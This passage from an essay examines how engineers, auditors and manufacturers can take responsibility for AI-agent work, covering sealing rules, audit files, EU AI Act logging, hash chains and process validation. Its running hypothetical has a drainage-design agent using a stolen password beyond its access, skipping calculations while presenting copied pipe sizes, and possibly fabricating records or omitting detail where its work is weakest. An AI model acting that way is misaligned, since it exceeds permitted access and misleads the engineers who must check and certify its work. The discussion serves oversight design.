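The Board appears to require both direction and a real check. The chief engineer, who directed the work without checking it closely, could not ethically seal it, and neither could the utility engineer, who checked drawings without directing the design. The Board accepts quite modest direction if the check is good, as in the case of the AI-drafted report. The drainage engineer who receives only drawings is most like the utility engineer, since other parties made the design decisions and hold the data behind them.

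### Reproducing the work without AI

In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors set out in more detail what responsible charge means when an engineer uses AI. The engineer must control the work directly, oversee all the data that goes into the AI system, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. The engineer should also review work in progress as well as the final product, use only verified data, and keep records of inputs, methods and checks.

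Much of this comes from the state's binding conduct rule, which Justia reproduces. The rule requires an engineer to have and use the authority to change or reject the work throughout its development. The engineer must also know the project's needs and limits, be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and accept full responsibility. If anyone disputes this, the engineer must demonstrate it, including by keeping records. The part about reproducing the output comes from the board's guidelines, not the rule.

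The drainage engineer could meet the rule by splitting the job into stages. They would approve the rainfall and soil data before the second sub-agent calculated anything, choose the layout, and review the flow calculations before the third sub-agent drew the plans. If they asked for the calculations for every branch, they would notice that the side branches had none. They would also have a chance to catch the change from a hundred-year storm to a ten-year storm while it was still easy to correct. They might still miss the stolen password unless they asked how the data sub-agent had obtained the soil records.

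Being able to reproduce the output is a separate requirement. An engineer who recalculates the pipe sizes checks the product independently, while the ability to do so shows only competence, which is also worth requiring. In its AI opinion, NSPE's Board recalls an engineer who bought a design program on CD-ROM and then offered to design facilities without any experience in that field. The program's advertising promised that even someone who had never designed a highway could do so by pointing and clicking. Someone that inexperienced would have little chance of noticing a mistake by the program.

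Taken literally, however, the requirement could exclude work that an engineer has checked thoroughly. Suppose an AI system compares a million pipe layouts and returns one that costs 10% less than any the engineer would have found. The engineer can confirm its flows and cost with conventional software, but could not have repeated the search. The engineer has reproduced the output if "output" means the calculated flows, but not if it means the choice of layout, and the guidelines do not specify which. A strict reading would give up the main advantage of problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

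NCEES has taken a less specific position. Its statement on AI, adopted in 2025, calls on licensed professionals to oversee and validate all critical processes and to check AI outputs independently. It also calls for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions, and encourages state boards to write more specific rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in January in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. In Canada, PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, published its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May.

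### Sealing another engineer's work

Utah law allows an engineer to seal some plans after reviewing them, even if they took no part in the design. Under the state's sealing statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, an engineer may seal plans they prepared or supervised, and also plans by another licensed engineer or architect from any US state. Before sealing another person's plans, the engineer must thoroughly review all the work for compliance with the law and professional standards, and make any necessary corrections.

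North Carolina is stricter about the same situation. An engineer there who seals a design that an out-of-state engineer has already sealed must still meet the full test of responsible charge, including review throughout the development of the work. With a finished design, that seems possible only by working through it again.

The Utah reviewer has some assurance beyond the drawings themselves because their author is licensed. The author has met the state's requirements for education, experience and examination, had a duty to control the work, can explain the decisions, and can lose the licence for doing it badly. The work is therefore more likely to be sound before the review begins. In effect, the reviewer relies on the author's responsible charge and adds a second check.

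This cannot be the whole explanation, because the statute offers the same route for plans by a person exempt from licensure, meaning someone whom the law allows to do that work without a licence. Not every unlicensed author qualifies. In *Opinion 2016 Sealing of AV Drawings* (2016), the Alabama Board of Licensure treated an audiovisual consultant's work as engineering, which a licensed engineer had to carry out or directly supervise. An AI agent has neither a licence nor an exemption, so an engineer in Utah could probably certify its plans only as work that the engineer prepared with a tool or supervised like a drafter's, and would again have to show control.

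Utah's land surveyors, by contrast, may seal only what they prepared personally or what their staff prepared under a surveyor's supervision. The statute gives no reason for the difference, but it makes sense, because a reviewer can recalculate the load on a beam from a complete set of drawings but can't tell from a finished map whether anyone measured the boundary in the field.

### What a lawyer's signature covers

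Lawyers should be a clear example if professions accept final review where someone can check the product line by line. They often sign court filings that junior colleagues drafted. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or a serious case for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence or are likely to after further investigation. The rule does not require the signer to have directed the drafting.

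The American Bar Association was similarly flexible about AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024, which said that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to check every later summary by hand.

Directing the work is not enough to certify its citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 case in a California appeal court, a lawyer had directed the work from the beginning. He drafted his briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and ran the result through other AI tools to look for errors. But he did not read the briefs again before filing, and most of the quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and held that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing.

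A judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, which fits the explanation. The AI-drafted report and the rules for Utah's surveyors fit it too. Other parts of the comparison fit less well. A signature on a brief also covers factual claims that nobody can check from the brief alone, so a reasonable inquiry may mean questioning the client or examining documents. Auditors sign opinions on accounts that other people prepared, but they must document the work behind those opinions. An engineer with good site data can recalculate much of a drainage plan, yet under NSPE's definition, reviewing the plan afterward is still not enough.

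Two other differences may help explain why engineers set a stricter rule. An opposing lawyer usually attacks a brief before a judge acts on it, while an undersized pipe may lie underground for years before a storm reveals the mistake. Engineers also have an economic interest in keeping the rule strict. In the utility case, NSPE's Board objected that sealing other people's designs devalues engineers' services and turns them into a commodity. This interest doesn't make the rule wrong, but it makes the rule's strictness weak evidence of how much later reviewers miss.

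### More work than anyone can supervise

Direct control takes time, and AI agents can produce work faster than an engineer can supervise it. Suppose an engineer needs six hours to direct and check a drainage design and has 30 hours a week, enough for five designs. If the firm wants 20 designs a week from its agents, the engineer has an hour and a half for each. Assume, as earlier, that one design in ten is unsound and that the shorter review passes 60% of the unsound designs instead of 5%. The engineer would then seal an unsound design more than once a week, instead of about once every 40 weeks.

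*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with a similar problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

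The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

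The most direct reply to the capacity objection is that thinner review did no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers who submitted an AI-authored change were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the following two weeks. He and colleagues read these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures don't capture undiscovered defects, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain, and the company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

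The study also provides little evidence of how closely the developers directed their AI tools. Code review is usually a second person's check on work that the author has already supervised, or should have. A developer who planned a change, corrected the AI's attempts and tested the result might satisfy much of NSPE's definition even if no colleague looked at it. The figures therefore show a shortage of independent checking, but not whether direction was also lacking. Reviewers also did not simply approve AI-authored code without scrutiny. Among changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, AI-authored ones were about as likely as others to receive human review, and took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review.

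Another reply is that the company chose to produce work faster than it could review it. A firm can limit its output to what the available reviewers can check, or decide which work needs less attention. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human approval. Programmers disagree about how much human review to keep. One article in the source list of *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes the idea that dropping human review removes the bottleneck as a fallacy of AI development.

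Licensed engineers have less freedom than this company to let work through without review, and their profession seems unlikely to relax its view of who is responsible. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, clients, technology companies, insurers, licensing bodies and other groups. All the groups held that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work when they use AI. Their agreement does not solve the shortage of hours, and it does not show what the profession as a whole thinks, because the institute chose its interviewees for their experience.

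The chief engineer in Case 86-2 had the same shortage with human staff. NSPE's code offers a partial solution. One engineer may coordinate and seal a whole project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment seal it. The chief engineer could have asked his licensed staff to do this. A sub-agent has no seal, so a licensed engineer would have to take charge of each segment it produces. At six hours a design, the drainage firm would need four engineers to keep up with 20 designs a week.

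## The view that the work must leave a record

Auditors have the drainage firm's problem on a larger scale. The partner who signs the audit of a big company cannot watch every colleague match invoices or count stock, and the opinion is a short and largely standard text. An investor can't tell from it how many invoices the team tested. Auditing standards therefore require the team to keep a file of its work. The partner must still direct and supervise the audit, but the file lets somebody who was not there find out afterwards what the team did.

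### What an outsider must be able to understand

The UK rule is in the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016) Audit Documentation* (2025), usually known as ISA 230. The audit file must let an experienced auditor who took no part in the audit work out which procedures the team carried out, when and how thoroughly, what results and evidence they produced, and which significant matters came up. It must also give the conclusions on those matters and the significant judgments behind them. This hypothetical auditor has practical audit experience and knows the standards, the business environment and the issues in the company's industry, so the file doesn't have to explain auditing to a layperson.

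ISA 230 also lists particular items that the file must hold. The right-hand column shows what each might mean for the drainage design.

| What an audit file must hold | A drainage equivalent |
|---|---|
| Which items the team tested, identified so that others can find them | The pipes whose calculations somebody checked |
| Who did the work, and when they finished | The sub-agent, its software version and the time |
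| Who reviewed the work, when and how far | The engineer's review of the rainfall data |
| Discussions of significant matters | The client's agreement to a different design storm |
| How the team dealt with information that conflicts with an important conclusion | A calculation that gave a larger pipe than the plan shows |
| Any departure from a requirement, and the reasons | A standard diameter used without a flow calculation |

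The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. The version of its *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 contains nearly the same test, which the PCAOB had adapted from a standard for government audits. It also requires the file to show clearly that somebody did the work. If doubts arise after the team has closed the file, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent explains how it chose a pipe only when someone asks, its explanation should be treated as weak evidence unless records made at the time support it.

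US teams must complete the file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. UK teams have 60 days to complete it. Neither may delete anything from a completed file, and anyone who adds to it must give the date, their name and the reason. The FRC explains that records written after the work are likely to be less accurate than those written at the time.

A file like this leaves the engineer fewer possible histories to consider. A genuine calculation for a pipe, dated before the plan, rules out a guessed diameter, but the engineer has to trust that the calculation is genuine.

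AS 1215 also requires other auditors whose work the lead audit firm relies on to document that work to the same standard, and either hand over their papers or give the lead firm access to them. The lead firm doesn't have to read everything, but before it releases its report, it must obtain and review certain items, including a list of the significant risks with the results of the related tests, and any important findings that contradict the conclusions. Under a similar rule, the calculation sub-agent in the drainage chain would have to report which branches were difficult and which calculations disagreed, along with its list of diameters.

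### Recording the use of an AI tool

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains how UK firms can apply ISA 230 when they use AI. A firm keeps a central account of each tool, covering what it does, how the firm gained confidence in it before use, and which versions staff may use. The file for each audit records the version, any changes to the settings, the data and prompts the team entered, why the tool was suitable, and how the team used the output. The more audits use a tool, the more of this information can stay in the central account. The guidance is not binding, and the FRC still judges firms against the standards.

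The FRC accepts less documentation when the team has confirmed the output in another way. For example, if the team uses a language model to research a company's market and checks every result against the cited sources, it may not need to document much about the model. This is consistent with the argument for checkable outputs.

A record of the tool's reasons can also lead the team to something the tool missed. In an example from the guidance, a tool checks journals, which are entries in a company's books, for possible fraud. It flags some because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that these values are correct, which suggests that the other journals with that description may be the odd ones. Those other journals turn out to record genuine transactions, but somebody had entered the wrong descriptions. A bare list of flagged journals would have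 given the team no reason to look at the others.

But explanations like these are often approximations. The FRC accepts methods that show which input features most influenced the output, but not how the model processed them.

The guidance is looser about repeated runs, and lets a team that runs a tool several times judge whether to document every run or only the last. ISA 230 similarly lets auditors leave out superseded drafts. Suppose the drainage agent calculates the size of one pipe three times, with different assumptions about how much rain soaks into the ground. It gets 600, 525 and 450 mm, and puts 450 mm on the plan because that fits the budget. A record of the third run alone would look like careful work. Under AS 1215, the other two results would belong in the file as contradictory information, but only if the certifier had identified them, which an engineer who never hears of those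 runs can't do.

### Errors between components

An agent with several components needs a record of more than its inputs and outputs. In its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI, the FRC uses the term "amplification" for the growth of small errors along a chain. For example, if a routine cuts the flow by 3% at each junction, the figure for water that entered at the top of the network is about 14% too low after the fifth junction. The drift from a hundred-year storm to a ten-year storm is "information distortion". The FRC also warns of "interface failures", in which components don't communicate as intended. One sub-agent might send a flow in litres per second to another that reads it as cubic metres per hour, which would then size the pipe for little more than a quarter of the real flow.

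The finished drawings contain only the last number in each of these sequences. The FRC recommends removing unnecessary steps, placing reviews at suitable points, and having the system record its goal, current state and key intermediate outputs. The record is meant mainly to keep the components on task, but it also lets the engineer compare the client's brief with the version that reached the third sub-agent.

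The FRC's contract-review example shows how this might work in an audit. To check a company's revenue, auditors often test a sample of its contracts. In the example, a firm uses AI to choose the contracts with the greatest risk of wrongly recorded revenue. The tool first divides each contract into passages and gives each passage a permanent identifier. A language model then extracts the passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators, such as the word "refund" or a contract longer than a set limit, need no interpretation. The model evaluates those that call for judgment in a separate step. Ordinary software then calculates a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold.

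Suppose one contract covers a machine and two years of maintenance. If these are separate obligations, the company may be able to record the machine's price at once but must spread the maintenance fee over two years. The model could misread the clause and give the contract too low a score. To reduce that risk, the firm's accounting specialists help write the criteria in the prompts, and the model must cite the passages it relied on. Before using the model, the firm also tests whether it refers deliberately ambiguous contracts to a person. During the audit, the model is supposed to do the same with this clause if it is unsure. The auditor then decides whether the obligations are separate, using criteria from the firm's training.

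The human checkpoint depends on the model flagging its own uncertainty. The FRC's example requires the auditor only to consider whether the selection fits what they know about the company and to watch for signs of a systematic fault, not to check the classification of every contract. If the model misreads the maintenance clause but reports high confidence, a person might never look at that contract. The auditor's file lists the selected contracts, their risk indicators and the tests performed. The FRC does not mention recording the contracts that fell below the threshold, so an outsider with only that file could not look for the misread one. The tool already records which indicators are present or absent in every contract, so keeping those records would add little work.

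The file also has to contain the selection itself. AS 1215 lets auditors describe some samples by a rule, such as every 40th invoice starting at number 452, because anyone with the invoices can rebuild the sample. A prompt and a version number may not be enough to rebuild a language model's selection. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who sat on the working group behind the FRC's guidance, calls generative AI "probabilistic by nature".

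### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring while it is in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

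The EU AI Act's Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the application date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

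A drainage-design agent might not count as high-risk. If it did, logs kept for only six months would be gone long before a pipe failed in its first severe storm ten years later. Article 12 logs also serve a different purpose from an auditor's file. A log can help a regulator see when a system malfunctioned without helping an outside engineer understand why it chose a 450 mm pipe.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

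Even a complete log may not help much with that second task. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research run of just over six hours that leaves more than 800 events in its log. The log records which model or program ran and for how long, but not which measurement supports a particular sentence in the resulting paper.

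Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the US propose recording each important claim as a separate entry. The entry links to the evidence and can note the exact value the agent took from it. Any check of the claim gets its own entry, with the result and the version of the checker.

In one example that Yin and colleagues made up to explain their design, the fourth draft of a paper contains the figure 87.4. The system extracts this as claim 23 and links it to the results of run 7. A checking program reads those results, finds 84.7 and marks the claim as failed. With the record, a reader can go straight to the failed check instead of seeing only a plausible number with two digits swapped. Yin and colleagues have not tested whether reviewers find more errors with the design, and they accept that it is useful only if it saves reviewers work.

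Yin and colleagues want each final claim to have linked evidence, a failed check or an explicit note that nothing supports it. On the drainage plan, every pipe size would be a claim, so the engineer could ask for all the sizes without a calculation and immediately get a list of the side branches. Yin and colleagues also distinguish a claim's origin from the evidence for it. A diameter copied from the neighbouring estate has a clear origin, but that doesn't show the pipe is large enough here.

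A claim link, like a witness, would not reveal the misprint in the rainfall table. But if the city later corrected the table, the engineer could follow the links to find all the pipes that depended on it.

### Making changes and gaps visible

After a flood, someone involved might want to change the record. A hash chain makes such a change harder to hide. A hash function turns any text or file into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a different text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the entry's contents and the previous code, so changing an early entry changes all the later codes.

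For example, a toy rule multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the figure in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous code, so the calculation starts from zero.

| Entry | Figure in the record | Original code | Code if the storm is changed to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design storm: 100 years | 100 | 010 |
| 2 | Peak flow: 240 litres a second | 940 | 310 |
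| 3 | Pipe diameter: 450 mm | 030 | 620 |

The second code is 7 × 100 + 240 = 940. The third calculation gives 7 × 940 + 450 = 7,030, which leaves 030. Now suppose that somebody changes the storm from 100 years to 10. The first code no longer matches the entry, and correcting it to 010 makes the second code wrong. They can recalculate all three codes, but the chain then ends in 620. An engineer will notice the change only if they kept a copy of the original 030 when the drawings arrived. The final code therefore has to be kept somewhere that the person changing the record can't reach.

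The toy rule is too simple for real use, because changing the storm to 10 and the flow to 870 also gives a final code of 030. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found a practical way to construct such a match.

Deleting the second entry would also break the chain, because the third code depends on it, but deleting the last entry would leave the chain intact. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a software developer's post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, recommends numbering the entries and marking the last one. If an agent acts three times but the record contains only entries 0 and 2, the checker reports that entry 1 is missing. The post also calls for a digital signature on every entry and a checker that shares no code with the logging tool, so that outsiders need not trust the operator. It promotes the developer's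 own open tool and argues that Article 12 effectively demands this kind of proof, though Article 12 does not mention signatures, numbering or independent checkers.

Numbering reveals a gap only if the missing entry once had a number. If the sub-agent never calculated the side branches, the numbers continue without a break, though the claim links still show that those pipe sizes have no evidence. If it logged nothing when it used the stolen password, neither method will reveal this. The engineer would need a record the agent did not control, such as the county's list of logins.

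### Cost, confidentiality and box-ticking

Software can write these records easily, but people still need time to read them. At half a minute per event, 800 events take more than six and a half hours to read, which is longer than the run in Yin and colleagues' illustration. Auditing standards don't require anyone to record or read everything. Under ISA 230, it is neither necessary nor practicable to document every matter considered, and the FRC warns that over-documentation takes time away from better uses. AS 1215 requires the team to write a completion document that identifies all significant findings, so a reviewer can start there and look up details as needed.

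Yin and colleagues suggest a similar way to limit the record, with identifiers and hashes for most items and detailed evidence links for selected claims. They call choosing how much detail to record for each claim the hardest open question. The drainage engineer could require full links for every pipe size and only hashes for draft drawings. Leaving the choice to the agent would be riskier, because it could omit detail where its work was weakest. Even records that nobody reads at first can be valuable, since investigators may need them after a flood.

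Confidentiality is a harder objection, because the record may contain the vendor's trade secrets or the client's private data. A hash chain can help if the vendor withholds the contents of an entry but leaves its hash in place. The engineer can see that the entry exists, and an inspector who opens it later can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed it. Yin and colleagues insist on keeping this trace because reviewers otherwise can't tell private evidence from missing evidence. Short entries need extra protection because pipes, for example, come in a limited number of standard diameters, so someone could hash each diameter and look for a match unless the system adds a secret random number to the entry before hashing it.

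The engineer cannot use the hash to check whether the hidden calculation is right. When information about a vendor's tool is missing, the FRC lets audit firms test the tool more thoroughly or obtain independent assurance, which means relying on somebody who has seen more. Missing information is likely to be a common problem. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, notes that most AI tools in auditing are features of existing products, and he wanted more advice on what firms should ask vendors. His colleague Ian Pay adds that smaller firms depend heavily on outside providers and that the guidance does not cover them in enough detail.

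Record-keeping can also become a formality. Goldman, Landes and Mayes describe US auditors who thought that signing off a step in the audit programme was enough to document it. One signed that he had tested whether people were eligible for a retirement plan, but kept no record of the evidence. A sign-off alone cannot show an outsider what the auditor did or found, and the standards already reject it as sufficient documentation. The PCAOB expects supporting papers behind initialled steps.

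An AI agent could fill in every box and add a page of convincing reasons without doing the work, so asking for longer records would achieve little. The engineer would do better to ask for calculation files and open some of them at random. If eight of the plan's 40 branches have no calculation, opening the files for ten random branches gives about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the eight, unless the agent has also fabricated the files. Recalculating those ten pipes from the drawings would not have revealed the missing calculations, because the standard diameter happened to be large enough.

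## The view that the process should be approved in advance

An engineer can learn about a job from its record only after the work is over. Manufacturers often need assurance earlier, because inspectors cannot fully check some products. They test the method, equipment and people before production starts, then rely on the results for everything they make the same way.

Welding is the usual example. Pulling a weld until it breaks shows how much load it could bear, but destroys it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) accepts in *Quality requirements for fusion welding of metallic materials* that testing cannot always verify a weld, and that its quality is "manufactured into the product, not inspected". Manufacturers therefore make trial welds, cut them up and test the pieces. If the pieces pass, the manufacturer sets the procedure, including the current and the filler metal,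 and each welder has to show that they can follow it. According to *Welding Quality*, by the British welding institute TWI, assessors may also look at the equipment, the storage of materials and the records. ISO (2025) has a separate standard for calibrating and validating the equipment that controls the welding variables.

### When a process needs validation

Clause 8.5.1 of ISO 9001, a quality management standard used in many industries, has a general rule for such work. In the aerospace version, quoted in a company manual, *8.5.1 Control of Production and Service Provision*, a producer must validate a process, and periodically revalidate it, if nobody can verify the output "by subsequent monitoring or measurement". That version calls these special processes. A companion page, *8.5.1.2 Validation and Control of Special Processes*, adds that the producer must set criteria for approving the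 process and conditions for keeping the approval. This wording is from the 2015 edition of ISO 9001. Brunato's *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026* describes a transition period for organizations certified under that edition.

The parallel rule for medical devices, clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, is broader. As reproduced in *7.5.6 Validation of processes for production and service provision*, it covers output that the manufacturer cannot or does not verify, so that defects appear only once the product is in use. A manufacturer who could inspect every item but chooses not to must therefore validate the process. Philips' *External Process Validation and Sampling Guideline* sets the same rule for the company's suppliers when they do not fully check their outputs. ISO's definition of a special process, as reproduced by the EU's railway agency ERA, also includes cost: it is a process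 whose output cannot be "readily or economically" validated. That covers the process behind a drainage plan that an engineer could recalculate in full but never has the time to.

*Process Validation Guidance* (2004), from the Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of medical device regulators and manufacturers, gives a decision tree for choosing between verifying the output and validating the process. A manufacturer should verify the output and control the process if verification is possible, sufficient and cost-effective. Otherwise it should validate the process, or redesign the product or process until a simple check is enough. A matrix product needs only the check. An agent's claim that it calculated the flow for every branch can't be verified if the engineer has only the drawings. The firm could validate the agent, or redesign the job so that the agent also hands over its calculations.

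### Sterile vials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same approach to medicines. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) states that inspection and testing alone, during production or at the end, cannot adequately assure quality. It gives the example of microbial contamination, which is hard to measure because sampling and detection have limits.

Suppose 1% of the vials in a batch of 10,000 contain bacteria. The manufacturer has to open a vial to test it, and can't sell it afterwards. The probability that a random sample of 20 vials contains no contaminated ones is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the batch will usually pass and about 100 contaminated vials will go to hospitals. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would have to open about 300 vials for a 95% chance of finding at least one contaminated vial. If the contamination rate were one in a million, it would have to open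 about 3 million, which is 300 times the size of the batch.

Validation can establish such low rates because people understand how sterilization works. Suppose each minute of steam kills nine in ten of the surviving spores. If a test vial starts with a million spores, about one should survive after six minutes, and the chance of any surviving after 12 minutes is about one in a million. That chance is too small to confirm by counting survivors in a few trials, but the manufacturer can confirm the tenfold drop during the early minutes and calculate the rest. The calculation is valid only if the same pattern holds in the coldest corner of the sterilizer, so the Global Harmonization Task Force recommends testing under worst-case conditions.

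No comparable law connects an AI agent's success on ordinary tests to its rate of rare failures, so a firm validating an agent mostly has to count failures, as with the 300 test storms.

The FDA divides validation into three stages. During process design, the manufacturer learns which conditions affect the product and sets limits for them. It then qualifies the process by checking the equipment and making full-scale batches, with more sampling than usual. After sales begin, it continues to collect data, because production is likely to reveal sources of variation that nobody had detected. Many manufacturers used to consider the second stage complete after three good batches, but a process that spoils one batch in ten would produce three good batches in a row 73% of the time. The 2011 guidance sets no fixed number of batches. It recommends enough sampling to give statistical confidence both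 within a batch and between batches, and says that manufacturers should not leave out bad results without a documented scientific reason.

Validation can raise the odds that a set of drawings is sound before the drainage engineer inspects it, but it doesn't show whether a particular set is sound. If validation raised the share of sound chains in the earlier example from 90% to 99%, about one in 163 designs sealed after the weaker inspection would come from an unsound chain, instead of one in 16. That rate is nearly as low as the stronger inspection achieved without validation.

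### Licensing a person

A professional licence applies the same idea to a person. Before engineers in the US can seal drawings, they typically have to earn a degree, pass examinations and work for several years under licensed engineers. They must then renew the licence, and the state board can fine them or take it away. The board relies on evidence that engineers can do such jobs and have reasons to do them properly, rather than inspecting each job.

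An AI agent can take a much longer examination than any person. A firm could give it 1,000 drainage problems overnight, and the results would apply to every copy with the same version and settings. But an examination written for people may not test for mistakes that no human candidate would make. Someone who can explain why pipes get wider downstream can almost certainly convert litres into cubic metres, but an agent may do the difficult part well and fail at the conversion.

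A tool can also gain supervised experience. The FRC describes audit firms that release a tool to a few teams before certifying it, and those teams often carry out the ordinary procedure in full as well. A drainage firm could have its engineers design the drainage for the first 50 estates themselves and compare their designs with the tool's. Renewal is straightforward because the firm can repeat the tests.

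Professional discipline is harder to reproduce for AI agents. The prospect of losing a licence gives an engineer a reason to take care on jobs that nobody will check. An agent has no licence or income to lose, although its vendor can lose customers or face a claim for damages. Withdrawing an agent does prevent further bad work. If version 4 of an agent misreads soil maps on one estate, the firm also has a reason to recheck every estate that version 4 designed, whereas one engineer's mistake is much weaker evidence about the work of the firm's other engineers.

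A licence also covers a wide field and depends on its holder to turn down unfamiliar work. In the case that NSPE's Board recalled, the engineer with the CD-ROM design program accepted such work. Audit firms certify AI tools for narrower purposes.

### Certifying a tool before auditors use it

The UK quality management standard ISQM (UK) 1 requires audit firms to have systems that give reasonable assurance that they conduct audits properly. The FRC notes that firms often meet this duty partly by certifying tools before their staff use them. Its guidance assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use case. Defining the use case broadly reduces the number of certifications needed, but each may take more work. The FRC intends the guidance to codify good practice it has already seen, according to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. The firm and the partner in charge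 of the audit remain fully responsible for its quality.

Certification often includes examining what goes into the tool and how its components fit together. For language models, this examination can be incomplete, because vendors may not disclose their training data or the internal logic of their components, and the firm can't evaluate prompts that auditors will write later. Testing the outputs may therefore matter more than it does for other software. The FRC suggests testing expected uses, edge cases, and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It also recommends a diverse set of cases, because it is hard to predict where these tools will do badly. Many outputs call for judgment, so testers may use structured criteria to mark them consistently.

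A vendor's own test results aren't conclusive. The FRC says outside assurance may be valuable, but a firm may still test the tool for its own use. The Global Harmonization Task Force is firmer about factory equipment, and says relying only on the supplier's validation is usually insufficient.

How many errors a firm can tolerate depends on what happens to the output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool summarizes the minutes of a company's board meetings. The firm tests it on companies of different sizes and sectors and improves the prompts after finding faults. It doesn't require perfect accuracy, because the auditor will also read the minutes. By contrast, nobody checks every classification the contract-review tool makes. For that tool, the FRC treats performance in testing as "a good proxy" for how well it extracts and evaluates content in real audits.

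The FRC also allows a firm to accept more faulty outputs from a tool if using it makes the whole audit safer than the alternatives would. An auditor who picks 50 contracts out of 5,000 by hand may never open most of the risky ones. A tool that reads all 5,000 and misses a few risky ones could still be an improvement. This is a strong argument for judging AI tools against existing practice instead of perfection, but the comparison depends on the tool working as well in audits as it did in testing.

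That depends on the firm still using the process it tested, the new work resembling the test cases, and the tool behaving in ordinary use as it did during the tests.

### A process that stays the same

The Global Harmonization Task Force wants manufacturers to evaluate every change in procedures, equipment or staff and consider how much of the validation to repeat. It also warns that small changes that go unnoticed or seem unimportant at the time can together undermine the validation. For processes such as sterilization, it therefore recommends considering periodic revalidation even if nobody has noticed a change.

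AI tools change often. The FRC notes that the audit firm or a third party may update a model, and recommends that firms monitor updates and control whether to install them. A firm may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected data. This can make the model worse at other tasks and weaken the firm's grounds for relying on the vendor's tests.

An update can make an agent's mistakes harder to catch even if it reduces their number. Suppose the old version often made mistakes where pipes discharge into tidal water, and the engineer knew this and always checked those pipes. The new version handles tides well but underestimates flows on steep ground. If the engineer still focuses on the tidal pipes, the mistakes on steep ground could be missed.

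An agent's process may also vary without any update. Unlike a welding procedure, which fixes the order of the steps, an orchestrating model may write a new work programme for each job. The drainage agent could calculate every branch one day and copy a diameter the next. The FRC notes that designers can fix the programme in advance, which usually reduces the risk but makes the system less flexible. A firm that lets the agent plan has to run each test several times to see how much the results vary.

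A firm can handle updates by keeping the approved version until it has tested the replacement. In a factory, this testing may not take long. The Global Harmonization Task Force explains that a new machine for a validated process needs installation checks and perhaps some performance tests, but most of the earlier work on operating limits still applies. Engineers can usually work out which results a new machine might affect. But a new language model could affect every step, so the firm may have to repeat all the tests.

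Software can repeat any test that it can also mark, but designs that need an engineer's judgment take much longer to check. If an engineer spends an hour and a half on each of 300 trial designs and has 30 hours a week, the review takes 15 weeks. METR estimates that the length of task agents can finish doubles in about the same time. The firm would approve each version just as a much more capable one became available, and would have to choose between the agent it has approved and the one its competitors use.

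### Work that resembles the tests

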